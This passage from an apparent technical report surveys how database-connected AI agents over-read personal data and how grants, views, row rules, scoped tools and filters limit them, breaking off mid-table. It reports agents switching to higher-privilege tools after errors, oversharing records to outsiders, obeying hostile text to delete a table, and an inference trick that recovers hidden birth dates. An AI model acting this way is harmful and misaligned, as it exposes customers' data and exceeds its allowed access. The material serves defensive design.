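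They also ran three of the smaller models with no tool failures. Two Qwen models used higher-privilege tools in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios, compared with 70.4% and 87.7% when the ordinary tools failed at first. The third model, Llama 3.1 8B, behaved the same either way.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, usually tried the three ordinary tools, received three errors, stopped and reported the problem. It used a higher-privilege tool in only 7.9% of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9% of all scenarios. The retailer would prefer an agent that tries again, but one that stops has not read anyone's address. An instruction to wait and retry when the restricted refunds table times out at night is easy to add and may keep the agent from reading the full customers table.

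A missing value can have a similar effect. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had web agents fill in forms for a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical appointment. The user supplied a summary that lacked one required value, but the agent could also access more sensitive records. The websites also encouraged the agents to provide optional details.

In the product return task, Claude Haiku 4.5 opened 2% of the sensitive sources when the summary was complete and 12% when a value was missing from it. On the medical form, GPT-5.4's share rose from 16.7% to 58.3%.

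Other results do not fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 opened at least 74% of the sensitive sources in the return task whether or not a value was missing. In the travel task, several models opened more of them when the summary was complete. In the job application, agents opened almost none, and three models invented an email address in every run. Cheong and colleagues call the missing value the primary driver of unauthorised disclosure, but their results on reading support a weaker conclusion. A missing value can lead an agent to open sensitive records, depending on the model and on how easy the value is to guess.

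An invented email address puts false information into the form, even though it doesn't expose anyone's records. An agent that fills in forms therefore needs explicit permission to leave a field blank and report that it did.

### Why agents collect too much

These experiments show when agents read too much but reveal less about why. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) propose that agents act as if missing something were worse than collecting too much. For instance, a banking agent asked to check a balance may also retrieve the transaction history and card details.

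Their account works like a bet. Let p be the probability that the task needs a certain tool, M the cost of leaving out a tool the task needs, and E the cost of calling one it does not need. Skipping the tool has an expected cost of p × M, and calling it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E. Calling it is the cheaper choice whenever:

```
p > E / (E + M)
```

If an omission is nine times as bad as an unnecessary call, the threshold for calling a tool is a 10% chance that it will be useful, so the agent will call one that is 85% likely to be useless. This bias could arise because users notice an incomplete answer immediately but rarely see an unnecessary query.

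The researchers tested the account on 720 requests in eight areas, including banking, health and human resources, with six tools available in each. Seven models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as the tasks needed. The wording of the request mattered most. Each request had a precise, a moderately specific and a vague version, all with the same minimum set of tools. The models called almost exactly the minimum number of tools when the request was precise, but about 2.7 times as many when it was vague. This fits the account, because a vague request makes more tools look possibly relevant.

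People who reviewed the extra calls for the researchers judged most of them unwanted or neutral, though some could be reasonable, since someone who asks a vague question may want a broader answer. The explanation for the extra calls remains an interpretation, because nobody has shown that the models make this trade-off. The study also counts tools, not the data they return, so one extra call could expose a single field or an entire history.

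A simpler cause is that an agent often cannot know where the relevant data is until it looks. In *Sophrosyne*, Jivrajani, Alagappan and Ganesan (2026) gave agents 157 questions to answer from databases. The agents could list the table names but had to open each table's description to see its columns. They opened as many as 65% more descriptions than the correct queries required, and letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference.

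When the database tool also indicated which tables were probably irrelevant, the excess fell by a factor of up to 4.6. GPT-5.4 then answered 54 questions correctly instead of 48, a small gain that is evidence against the assumption that an agent needs to see more to answer well. The agents in this study were reading column names, which don't expose anyone's data. But if the descriptions are poor, an agent may have to look at live rows to find out what a column contains, so good descriptions of the retailer's tables and columns also help protect privacy.

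### What the figures say about current agents

None of these studies tested the most capable models of late 2026, and their results do not show that newer models consistently read less. In *PrivacyPeek*, GPT-5.1 had lower exposure than GPT-4.1 and completed more tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only slightly lower exposure than Claude Sonnet 4 and completed fewer tasks. In *OverAct*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro called 2.39 times as many tools as necessary, compared with 1.18 for the older DeepSeek-V3, though V3's figure is probably low because it tended to leave out tools that the task needed.

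The percentages also do not translate directly into how often agents read too much in everyday queries, because most of the tasks were designed with something tempting just outside the scope. An agent with well-restricted tools would meet fewer such temptations. The retailer's agent would meet one in almost every query, because its customers table always contains fields that the task does not need. None of the studies tested the retailer's situation, in which an agent has free use of SQL on a large table of real people.

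The researchers also decided themselves what each task required. Such judgements can be fairly consistent. The two people who labelled the original 240 requests for *OverAct* disagreed on only 22, mostly moderately specific ones. But they applied one strict rule, that only what the user's words require is in scope. A company with a looser rule would count fewer violations in the same runs.

These limits affect the exact rates more than the comparisons within a study. When the same model does the same tasks and only the user's availability changes, the invented data cannot explain a difference in the rates.

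### Telling the agent to read less

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues reran five of the *PrivacyPeek* models with a prompt that assigned them a privacy-aware role, listed protected categories such as health and financial records, and told them never to expose such data without authorisation. Exposure fell from 20.56% to 11.77% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.22% to 36.47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For all five models, the exposure rate remained more than half of what it had been without the instruction.

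This prompt is mainly about disclosing data, so one might expect an instruction about reading to work better. *PrivacySkills* included one. It told agents to prefer the least intrusive source that was sufficient, and on average it made almost no difference. Biéchy and colleagues also tried labelling the sources. Next to each description, the agent saw whether the source's intrusiveness was minimal, low or extreme. Parkinson and colleagues did much the same for tools, showing whether each could read, write or administer data, with a privilege score from 1 to 10. Averaging the results across the models in each study gives:

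| Guidance | Confidential source opened (Biéchy and colleagues) | Higher-privilege tool used (Parkinson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 52.8% |
| Instruction only | 28.9% | 43.8% |
| Labels only | 22.7% | 49.1% |
| Instruction and labels | 14.9% | 35.8% |

Combining the instruction with labels worked best in both studies. Either one alone is of limited use, because the agent needs to know which source is least intrusive and have a reason to choose it.

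The instruction alone did more in the study by Parkinson and colleagues, possibly because it also told agents to respond to an error by retrying the tool or trying another with the same privileges. Labels alone mainly led agents to try more of the ordinary tools first, but they often still used a powerful one afterwards.

Incorrect labels can also mislead agents. Biéchy and colleagues swapped the labels so that the confidential source appeared minimally intrusive and asking the user appeared extremely intrusive. Agents then opened the confidential source in 33.8% of runs even with the privacy instruction, more than with no guidance. Two of the five models accounted for most of the increase. Whoever maintains the labels should therefore check them, and nobody should be able to change them through data that the agent reads.

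A label also has to be visible before the agent opens the source. In 44 *PrivacyPeek* tasks, a warning such as "CONFIDENTIAL", followed by a prohibition on sharing, appeared in the sensitive text itself, so the agent had already read the data when it saw the warning. The warnings did not reliably prevent later disclosure either. Disclosure under questioning was at least 3 percentage points higher in these tasks than in the rest for five models, and at least 3 points lower for three. This does not show that warnings cause disclosure, because the two groups of tasks differed in other ways and a single task shifts the result for the marked group by 2.3 points. But it suggests that the retailer should not rely on a line in the call-centre notes asking readers to keep them confidential.

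Instructions may also change what an agent submits more than what it reads. In *GapLeak*, explicit limits on the sources agents could open and the fields they could submit eliminated unauthorised disclosure on the medical form, but the agents still opened many of the sensitive records.

Companies that train models can also teach them to prefer ordinary tools. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to do this and to tolerate temporary errors, which reduced its rate of premature higher-privilege use from 64.9% to 27.0%. General safety training made two other models much better at refusing harmful requests but did not have this effect, and one of them used higher-privilege tools more often afterwards (60.7% of the time, up from 50.4%). An agent trained to refuse harmful requests may therefore still read a customer's entire file to answer a routine question.

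A company that rents its model can instead add a check before each tool call. In *OverAct*, agents had to justify every planned call by pointing to the user's request, and a filter removed the calls they could not justify. This reduced the excess, weighted by the kinds of personal data each call exposed, by 43%. Asking for justifications without removing any calls achieved much less. Giving the agent an exact list of permitted tools also substantially reduced the excess, without causing it to miss more of the tools it needed. *OverAct* treats that list as an ideal case, because someone has to know in advance what each request requires. The retailer does know this for a recurring task such as tracing double refunds, and it can enforce the list through the database's permissions.

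## Restricting what the database and its tools return

Database permissions can prevent an agent from opening a customer's file, whereas an instruction to read less only makes it less likely. If the database is set not to return birth dates to the retailer's agent, the agent cannot get them from it even if the model ignores its instructions, misunderstands the task or obeys a command that someone hid in a complaint form.

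The law favours controls of this sort. Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design and by default, requires a controller to build principles such as data minimisation into its systems, both when it decides how to process data and during the processing. By default, it may process only the personal data that each specific purpose requires, which limits how much data it collects, how far it processes them, how long it keeps them and who can access them. The article lets a company weigh the state of the art, the cost and the risks, so it does not prescribe any one control. But database permissions are well established and cheap, so a retailer that relied on a prompt instead would have trouble justifying that choice.

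### Grants and views

Every query runs under a role, an account in the database with its own list of rights. The setup guide of an off-the-shelf connector is a poor source for that list. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public programs that link agents to SQL databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools. In 81.5% of them, the setup material called for broader rights than the code appeared to use, such as the right to change data for a program that only read it. One program's setup material recommended a superuser account, which has unrestricted rights, to read three tables of metadata.

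Ma and colleagues also connected a reporting tool under an administrator's login and exposed the agent to hostile text. The agent sent a command to delete a table of names and email addresses, and the database carried it out because the login allowed it.

A read-only role prevents this, but it may still read every table. The retailer can narrow it by granting named columns. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, this takes two commands:

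```
CREATE ROLE refund_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (refund_id, provider, times_paid,
              first_paid_at, second_paid_at)
  ON refunds TO refund_agent;
```

If the role has no other rights, it can read five columns of one table and change nothing. A `SELECT *` query fails, so the agent has to name the columns it wants. If developers add columns later, the agent can't read them until someone grants access.

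Column grants have a drawback, though. PostgreSQL requires the right to read a column even if a query only filters on it, so the agent can no longer count the double refunds to Irish customers. If the administrator grants the country and customer number columns, the agent can count Irish customers but can also list every customer's country. A view, which is a saved query that other queries can treat as a table, avoids this:

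```
CREATE VIEW refund_totals AS
SELECT r.provider, c.country, COUNT(*) AS refunds,
       COUNT(*) FILTER (WHERE r.times_paid = 2) AS paid_twice
FROM refunds r
JOIN customers c ON c.customer_id = r.customer_id
GROUP BY r.provider, c.country;

GRANT SELECT ON refund_totals TO refund_agent;
```

The agent can now read totals by provider and country without any right to the customers table, because PostgreSQL normally checks the view owner's rights to the underlying tables. The retailer can also use a view to restrict rows, for example to the 312 double refunds.

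A view restricts nothing if the agent's role can also read the underlying tables. Even if it can't, a row for a country with only one refund still describes a single customer. The view can leave out groups of fewer than ten, but it should then report how many refunds it left out, or the agent will treat the remaining totals as complete.

### Whose rights the agent uses

Row-level security lets the database return different rows to different people. Suppose the retailer has 60,000 customers, 4,000 of them in Ireland, and each regional finance manager may see only the customers in their own country:

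```
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_country ON customers FOR SELECT
USING (country = (SELECT country FROM managers
                  WHERE login = current_user));
```

For each query, the database looks up the country of whoever is logged in and returns only the matching customers. The Irish manager now asks the agent how many customers there are, and the agent sends `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers`. The answer depends on the login:

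| Login that runs the query | Customers counted |
|---|---|
| The Irish manager's own | 4,000 |
| A service account with ordinary read rights | 0 |
| A service account that owns the table | 60,000 |
| A service account with superuser rights | 60,000 |

The ordinary service account gets nothing because it has no entry in the managers table. A developer may try to fix this by giving the account wider rights, but the agent can then read every customer's record on behalf of a manager who is allowed to see only 4,000. PostgreSQL's documentation explains the last two rows. Table owners bypass row-level security unless they turn on `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`. Superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always bypass it.

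A view uses its owner's rights by default, so one that belongs to the owner of the customers table also skips the row rules. The `security_invoker` setting, available since PostgreSQL 15, makes a view use the rights of whoever runs the query instead.

*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) identifies the mismatch between a shared account and the current user as a risk specific to agents that work with databases, and practitioners have already warned about broad service accounts. It is safer to run each query with the rights of the person who asked. The program around the agent can log in as that person, or log in as a service account and record the person's name in a session setting that the row rules check. The second method is unsafe if the agent writes its own SQL, because an ordinary `SELECT` can call a PostgreSQL function that changes such settings. The agent could then query the database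 as a different manager.

The user's rights are often still too broad. A head of finance may need to read every refund in the course of a year, but not to find out why 312 went out twice. So the agent should have only the rights that the user has and the task requires. One way to do this is to give each manager a second login for the agent, with the same row rules but access only to the columns the task requires. An overnight job has no user, so it needs its own service account with rights for that job only.

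Companies that cannot give each program its own account can use software built by Ma and colleagues as a partial substitute. It runs on the same computer as the database connector, identifies which program sent a query, and blocks the query if it exceeds that program's limit. In their tests, it added 28 microseconds to the average query and reduced median throughput by 13.6%. It would have stopped the agent from deleting the table. But it distinguishes only between reading, changing and administering data, so any program allowed to read data can still retrieve the records of all 60,000 customers.

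### Access for a stated purpose

Roles and row rules depend on who is asking, but under the GDPR the reason for the request also matters. Before the GDPR existed, *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed that every query carry a purpose and that the database check that purpose against those for which the company collected the data.

Their example is an online bookseller. Alice agrees to the use of her data for her purchase only, while Bob also agrees to recommendations. The checks happen in three steps:

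1. Before the query runs, the database checks that this user may use the columns in it for the stated purpose. If a customer service employee requests credit card numbers for the purpose "purchase", the database refuses, because only the charging application may read them.
2. While the query runs, the database skips the records of people who have not agreed to the purpose. A query for "recommendations" returns Bob's books but not Alice's.
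3. Before returning the results, the database compares the query with that user's normal pattern. Customer service may read email addresses, but an employee who suddenly collects all of them triggers an alarm.

Agrawal and colleagues also listed problems they could not yet solve, including how to generate the smallest query that answers a question. They pointed out that the need for one field can depend on the value of another. For example, a lender may need an applicant's assets only if their salary is below some threshold. An agent can handle this by fetching the salary first.

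Purpose-based control has since reached production. *Data Guard* (Tran, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2025) reports that LinkedIn's system for its data warehouses covers more than 20,000 table accesses a day. The system masks data according to the purpose of access, labels on the data and members' own preferences, as Ramu and Desai (2024) explained in a conference talk, *Policy Enforcement*.

The weak point of restricting access by purpose is that the stated purpose may be false. *Contextual and Granular Policy Enforcement in Database-backed Applications* (2018) notes that a health record system has to trust the person requesting a record if that person also states the purpose. An agent that labels its own queries creates the same problem, because a model that has strayed from its task can still label a query for birth dates "refund fault". The surrounding program should instead attach the purpose,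 based on the type of task the workflow owner approved, and the model should be unable to change it.

### A limit for the whole task

The alarm in the bookseller's database tracks what a user collects over a day. Most permissions apply to one query at a time, so they work poorly for an agent that sends dozens. If the retailer limits each query to 50 rows, the agent can still read all 312 double refunds in seven queries.

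*FactGate* (Wu, 2026) sets a budget for the whole task, including any parts the agent delegates to other agents. The system counts distinct values, so reading the same five refunds twice counts them only once, and splitting a query into pages does not evade the budget. It separately counts the source values behind each result, because an average over a million salaries is a single number that a row limit would barely restrict. The system releases each result only after confirming that the budget covers it.

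This precision made queries take between 22 and 144 times as long as direct ones, and the system accepted only 55% of the 40 queries that a language model wrote for the test. The system also works on fixed reporting copies of the data, so it suits an analysis of last month's refunds better than a question about an order placed this morning. A retailer could get part of the benefit from a simple counter in the program that runs the agent.

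No limit on returned values fully prevents an agent from working out values it cannot see. An agent that can filter on birth dates without seeing them can ask whether a customer was born before 1975, then before 1960 or 1990 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Sixteen such queries are enough to identify any date within a century. Wu's system limits how many distinct conditions a task can use, but its default limit of 128 is far more than this method needs. The retailer should therefore allow filtering on a sensitive column only when the task needs it.

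### Tools that return only what was asked for

Many agents call ready-made tools such as `get_refund` instead of writing SQL, so the tool's developer decides what the agent receives. Developers often return the whole record because they cannot predict what a caller will need.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, describe a user who asked an agent to email the date and amount of a payment to an auditor. The tool that read the transaction record returned all of it, and the agent forwarded the credit card number and security code along with the date. They then tested how common this is in five existing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, all running on the same language model. Each test led the agent from a tool that reads data to one that sends data to an outsider. The agents completed 2,337 of these paths at least once, and on 759 of them (32%) they sent the outsider something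 that the user had not asked to share and the task did not require. In those cases, about 80% of the fields sent were unnecessary.

Claude Code overshared in 12% of completed runs and Codex in 34%, although they used the same model, so the program around the model also affects what an agent discloses. The kind of work mattered more. The rate was 42% for social platforms and 36% for office collaboration, but only 5% for data management, the closest match to the retailer's agent. Lin and colleagues do not explain the low figure. It also covers only what agents send, so an agent that reads a whole record and forwards only the date counts as a success. These percentages come from requests designed to end in a message to an outsider, so they do not show how often agents overshare in ordinary use.

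The retailer can remove the cause by making the caller choose. A refund tool might have this definition:

```
get_refunds(refund_ids, fields)
  fields:  required; any of refund_id, provider,
           first_paid_at, second_paid_at, status
  limit:   50 refunds per call
  returns: the rows, total_matches, has_more
```

The list of fields has no default, and no value stands for "everything". A call without the list returns an error that names the available fields, so the agent can correct the call in its next step. The tool should apply the list before it returns anything to the agent. The last line of the definition reports how many records matched and whether more remain, which matters for accuracy as well as privacy.

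### Restricting SQL as the model writes it

An agent that writes free SQL against a restricted database will sometimes hit an error or give up, even if a permitted query could have answered the question. Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, reduce this problem by preventing the model from writing a forbidden query in the first place. They assign each column one of four permissions:

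| Permission | Show it | Filter or join on it | Count, sum or average it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Condition only | No | Yes | No |
| Aggregate only | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden | No | No | No |

A language model writes in small units called tokens and gives every possible next token a score. When a column name must come next, the PCC-SQL method works out from the text so far how the query would use that column. It then sets the scores of names forbidden for that use to minus infinity, so the model has to pick a permitted one. If salaries are "aggregate only", the model can write a query for their average but not one that lists them. If no permitted column remains, the system refuses.

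Miyamoto and colleagues compared this with four alternatives on 1,034 questions. One put the rules in the prompt, and another let the model retry up to three times after a violation. A third used a method from *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), in which a second call to a model checks the finished SQL and can reject it. The fourth, IterGen, checked the query while the model was writing it and went back to try again when a column broke the rules. The table shows how often each method produced a forbidden query and how often it produced a permitted one that ran:

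| Method | Forbidden, Qwen 7B | Permitted, Qwen 7B | Forbidden, Qwen 32B | Permitted, Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 30.7% | 50.1% | 4.8% | 25.8% |
| Up to three retries | 0.4% | 50.2% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Check by a second call | 13.0% | 28.1% | 1.4% | 18.3% |
| IterGen | 2.3% | 55.8% | 2.5% | 56.6% |
| PCC-SQL | 0% | 88.7% | 0% | 80.6% |

Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, still wrote a forbidden query for 20.4% of the questions when the rules were in its prompt. The larger Qwen model rarely broke the rules with the first three methods, but mainly because it refused so often. PCC-SQL avoided both forbidden queries and frequent refusals, but on questions whose natural answer the rules allowed, the query the larger Qwen model wrote with it returned the right result only 48.2% of the time.

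The database still has to make its own check. PCC-SQL needs access to the model's token scores, so Miyamoto and colleagues could test it only on open models, and a company that rents a commercial model usually cannot use it. It covers only basic SQL. It also has no effect on a query that comes from a script or another tool. And because it judges only how a query uses each column, some permitted queries reveal exactly what the rules were meant to protect. Suppose refund amounts are "aggregate only" and refund IDs are public:

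```
SELECT AVG(amount) FROM refunds WHERE refund_id = 88213;
```

A query that averages a single amount reveals that amount. A view that leaves out small groups would block the query, whichever program sent it. Constrained generation is better seen as a way to get more useful answers within the permissions than as a replacement for them.

### Lookups that hide the right customer

Restrictions can also do harm. If an agent looks up a customer by name, the most economical tool returns one record and nothing about anyone else. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested what happens when two records match. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and there are two reservations under that name. The agent should ask which one the user means. The researchers changed only what the search returned, and recorded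 how often agents went ahead with an irreversible action:

| Matching records | What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | That record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | The first record only | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, looked up the second record whenever a count revealed it, and then held back. Without the count, they acted almost as if only one reservation existed, so a more capable model cannot compensate for a tool that doesn't show that a second record exists.

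Zhao and colleagues then used a simulated shop, where they gave the customer making the request a namesake with the same postal code. If the lookup returned only the first match and the namesake came first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers compared this lookup with three others, for a customer who knew their own street address. The figures for the first three average over which customer comes first in the database:

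| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's details | Named the other customer's street | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, street partly masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| No match until the street fits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Showing every match reduced the errors, but the agents read both profiles and often passed on details from the wrong one. The masked list hid the house number but not the street name. Agents then read out both streets and let the customer choose, which revealed where the namesake lived.

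The last lookup worked best. It reported that two customers matched, requested a street address and returned an account only if the address matched one of them. The server compared the addresses, so the agent never received the other customer's record. The zeros follow from this design if the customer is truthful. The more informative result is that agents completed as many tasks as when there was only one customer (66.0%). The lookup still reveals that a namesake exists, and it returns the account to anyone who knows the street address, so the shop also has to verify who is asking.

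Tools that return only the first match seem to be rare outside benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues had a language model review 418 lookup tools, and nearly all the deployed ones that limit their results allow at least ten records, enough to show both namesakes. But a company that trims its lookups to protect privacy could easily create the problem. Row-level security can have a similar effect because it removes rows without an error message. The Irish manager's agent might find 20 double refunds and report 20 as the company's total.

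A tool can therefore withhold what other records contain, but it should indicate when its result may be incomplete. A search should return a count of all matches or a notice that more exist. Where even a count would reveal too much, the tool can state the limit of the search instead, for example "Irish customers only". Before the agent changes anything, the tool should require a detail that distinguishes the possible records and check it on the server. For a refund, an order number is better than a street, because a finance manager can find the number without opening the customer's profile. If nobody can supply such a detail, the tool should refuse the change and pass the case to an employee allowed to see both records.

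## Working on records the model never sees

In the safest of the shop's lookups, the server compared the street addresses itself, so the agent never received the other customer's record. The same approach works for larger jobs. A scoped view keeps a column away from the agent, but some tasks use data that the model doesn't have to read. For example, the model can write to a customer without seeing the email address, as long as the mail server has it.

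### Running the work outside the context

When an agent calls tools one at a time, every result passes through the model. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an alternative in which the agent writes a short program, a separate environment runs it, and only what the program prints enters the model's context. In one example, a program fetches a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows, picks out the pending orders, and prints how many there are, along with the first five.

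Those five rows are also the method's weak point. The environment holds back everything except the printed output, but the model controls what is printed. If it prints a few rows to check its work, it reads any names in them. Error messages can also expose record values to the model, because many quote the value that caused the error. The company can limit this by letting only numbers and fixed status words out of the environment. It also has to clean up the files that programs leave behind. In another of Anthropic's examples, the agent saves up to 1,000 contacts with their email addresses so that a later run can continue from there.

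Anthropic does not report how the method affects accuracy. In one example, the method reduced the text the model had to process from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, mainly because the agent loaded only the tool descriptions it needed. The method requires a secure environment with resource limits and monitoring. It is already in commercial use. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Code execution tool*, Claude filters web search results in such an environment before they reach its context.

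Showing a model only a summary is most likely to reduce accuracy by preventing it from detecting odd data. If `times_paid` counts attempted payments, a total of 312 looks as plausible as it would if the field counted only completed payments. The program should therefore also print simple checks, such as how many values were empty and how many rows each step dropped.

### Correcting 312 refunds by number

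Suppose the retailer has confirmed with its payment providers that 312 customers received their money twice. The manager wants the agent to record each second payment as an overpayment and notify the customers.

The company provides two tools. `correct_refunds` takes refund IDs and changes the accounts. `send_letter` takes refund IDs and the name of an approved template, looks up each customer's name, email address and amount, and sends the letter. The agent writes this program:

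```
ids   = query("SELECT refund_id FROM refunds WHERE times_paid = 2")
fixed = correct_refunds(ids, run="double-refunds-1")
mail  = send_letter("refund_paid_twice", fixed.done,
                    run="double-refunds-1")
print(len(ids), len(fixed.done), mail.sent, mail.failed)
```

It prints `312 312 312 0`. The agent has corrected 312 refunds and notified 312 customers, and its context contains four numbers. A company without a code environment can have the agent pass the 312 IDs in ordinary tool calls. The model then reads the IDs but still sees no names or addresses.

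Because the agent cannot see who receives the letters, the tools have to catch mistakes it would miss. The mail tool should not accept addresses or free text, so that a command hidden in a complaint cannot redirect or rewrite a letter. Both tools should refuse any ID outside the 312 that the manager approved. The `run` label lets them skip refunds they have already handled. Without it, an agent that retried after a timeout could write to customers twice, much as the retry job paid them twice. If a letter can't be delivered, the mail tool should return the refund ID and a code such as `no_address` instead of the bounced email, which would contain the customer's address. An employee should also read one finished letter before the rest go out.

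### Stand-ins for names and addresses

Some tasks require the model to work through individual records, for example to draft a different reply to each customer. A program between the tools and the model can then replace the sensitive values with placeholders. Anthropic's example is an agent that copies contacts from a spreadsheet into Salesforce, a customer database. If the agent looks at the rows, it sees `[NAME_1]`, `[EMAIL_1]` and `[PHONE_1]`. When it uses a placeholder in its next tool call, the program looks up the real value and sends that to Salesforce. Engineers call this tokenisation, but it is unrelated to the tokens in which a language model writes.

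Anthropic gives no accuracy figures for this either. The nearest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who removed personal details from open-ended chat prompts. Before judging each reply, they put the original details back in, much as a receiving tool would. GPT-5 could do without most of the details, but the smallest model could do without only 19.3%. Stand-ins may therefore reduce a small local model's accuracy much more than a large one's, though the study didn't test database queries.

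The model loses accuracy when the value itself matters. It cannot detect that `[NAME_7]` contains an apostrophe or that `[EMAIL_3]` lacks an @ sign. It can still match two accounts that share an address if the program always uses the same stand-in for the same value. Consistent stand-ins also let the model link all of one person's records, so the program should use them only when the task requires it.

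A more serious failure occurs if the program restores the real value for any tool the agent calls. A planted instruction could then cause the agent to send `[EMAIL_1]` to an outside service, which would receive the customer's real address. The program therefore needs a list of which tools may receive which values. Anthropic notes that a company can set fixed rules of this kind.

### A filter that chooses what the agent sees

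Stand-ins work when someone knows in advance which columns are sensitive. For a personal assistant, what counts as sensitive depends on the task, since a doctor's office may need to know about an allergy and a recruiter does not. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) gave this decision to a second language model.

"AirGapAgent" proposes a way to stop outsiders from talking an agent into revealing too much. In one example, an agent is booking a restaurant table when the other party claims that aliens have invaded and will attack unless the agent reveals the user's age. To guard against this, a filter model reads the task and the user's data and selects the relevant details before the conversation begins. It never sees the outsider's messages. The agent that holds the conversation receives only the selected details, so even if it believes the story about the aliens, it has little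 to give away. If the outsider has a good reason to ask for more, the user has to approve the request.

The researchers tested this on invented user profiles and tasks such as booking a table or a vaccination:

| Agent | Appropriate details shared | Private details withheld | Withheld under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, all data | 98.9% | 94.4% | 45.2% |
| Gemini Ultra, filtered data | 88.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
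| GPT-4, all data | 79.6% | 93.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4, filtered data | 78.9% | 97.0% | 86.8% |

The filter withheld some details that the task needed, which lowered usefulness by about ten percentage points for Gemini Ultra and less than one for GPT-4. The models date from 2023 and early 2024. Gemini Ultra also produced the labels for what was appropriate to share, so its scores may be inflated.

The filter needs a specific description of the task to work well. When the researchers gave it only a broad area, such as "recommend" instead of a request for a film to watch tonight, the share of private details it withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without an attack. For film recommendations, it fell to 50%. A purpose as vague as "Improve refund handling" would probably weaken a filter at the retailer in the same way.

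The filter model also reads everything, so it has to run somewhere the company trusts. *Minim* (2026) uses a local filter that needs no large language model when it runs. It works on the structured list of buttons, fields and text on a screen, and passes on about 12% of the items. Llama 3 8B, prompted to do the same job, passed on 27.6% and had about twice the leakage score. A much larger Llama model did only slightly better, so a bigger model is not an easy fix. The 12% figure sounds stricter than it is, because most items on a screen are irrelevant to any one task.

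*ToolMinimize* (2026) applies its filter later, rewriting a tool call to reduce the personal data in it before the tool runs. This protects people from the tool's operator, but the model has already read the data. The filter works best when each tool's description marks the fields that are strictly necessary. Otherwise it relies on which fields the developer made compulsory, so a tool with a compulsory birth date field would probably still receive the date.

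### Hiding the question from an outside model

A question can be sensitive even if the model never receives a row. Suppose a doctor asks a vendor's model to write a query that counts the HIV-positive patients admitted to a New York hospital. The vendor learns that the database records HIV status and that someone is asking about it. Abedini, Mohapatra and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSQL*, use this example to introduce a method that hides both the question and the schema:

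1. A small model on the organisation's own computers matches words in the question to tables, columns and values.
2. A program replaces them with symbols, so the question becomes "How many T1 did the V1 T3 with C3 as V2?"
3. The outside model writes an SQL query using the symbols.
4. The local program restores the real names and runs the query, and the small model corrects any remaining errors.

They tested it on 300 difficult questions from BIRD, a standard benchmark for writing SQL:

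| Model that writes the SQL | What the vendor sees | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Everything | 75.66% |
| GPT-4.1 with MaskSQL | All but people's names, jobs and places | 62.66% |
| GPT-4.1 with MaskSQL | Symbols for every table, column and value | 55.66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, run locally | Nothing | 50.66% |

The middle column describes what the method aims for. In practice, full masking hid only 61.36% of the sensitive words in the questions, because the small model missed the others. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to guess the masked words from their context, it recovered about a quarter of them. Even with perfect masking, it would have recovered about 14%.

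Full masking therefore lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, let more than a third of the sensitive words through, and was only 5 points more accurate than the best local alternative. An organisation that cannot reveal its questions would do better to run the strongest local model it can afford. The retailer has little reason to hide a column named `provider`. If the manager asks about one customer, the retailer can replace that customer's name and leave the rest of the question readable.

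### Labels that travel with the data

The methods so far remove data before the model or a tool receives it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a system that labels data and checks the labels before each tool call. One label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read a payroll file, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read a refund report, then only Ben and Cara may read a summary that draws on both. If the agent tries to email the summary to Dan, the program around the model blocks the call, whatever caused the model to request it.

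Another label records whether the data comes from a trusted source. Text from a complaint form is untrusted, since anyone could have written it. Once the model has read untrusted text, the program blocks consequential actions such as payments. These blocks would soon make an agent useless, so the researchers' system, FIDES, stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can pass that name to a mail tool without reading the emails.

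If the next step depends on the content, a separate model without tools can read it and return an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. For the retailer's 14 unexplained refunds, the separate model could read each customer's call notes and answer whether an employee reissued the refund. The agent would then receive 14 yes-or-no answers instead of years of notes.

Costa and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The table shows how many tasks it completed when nobody was attacking:

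| Setting | No protection | Label checks alone | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
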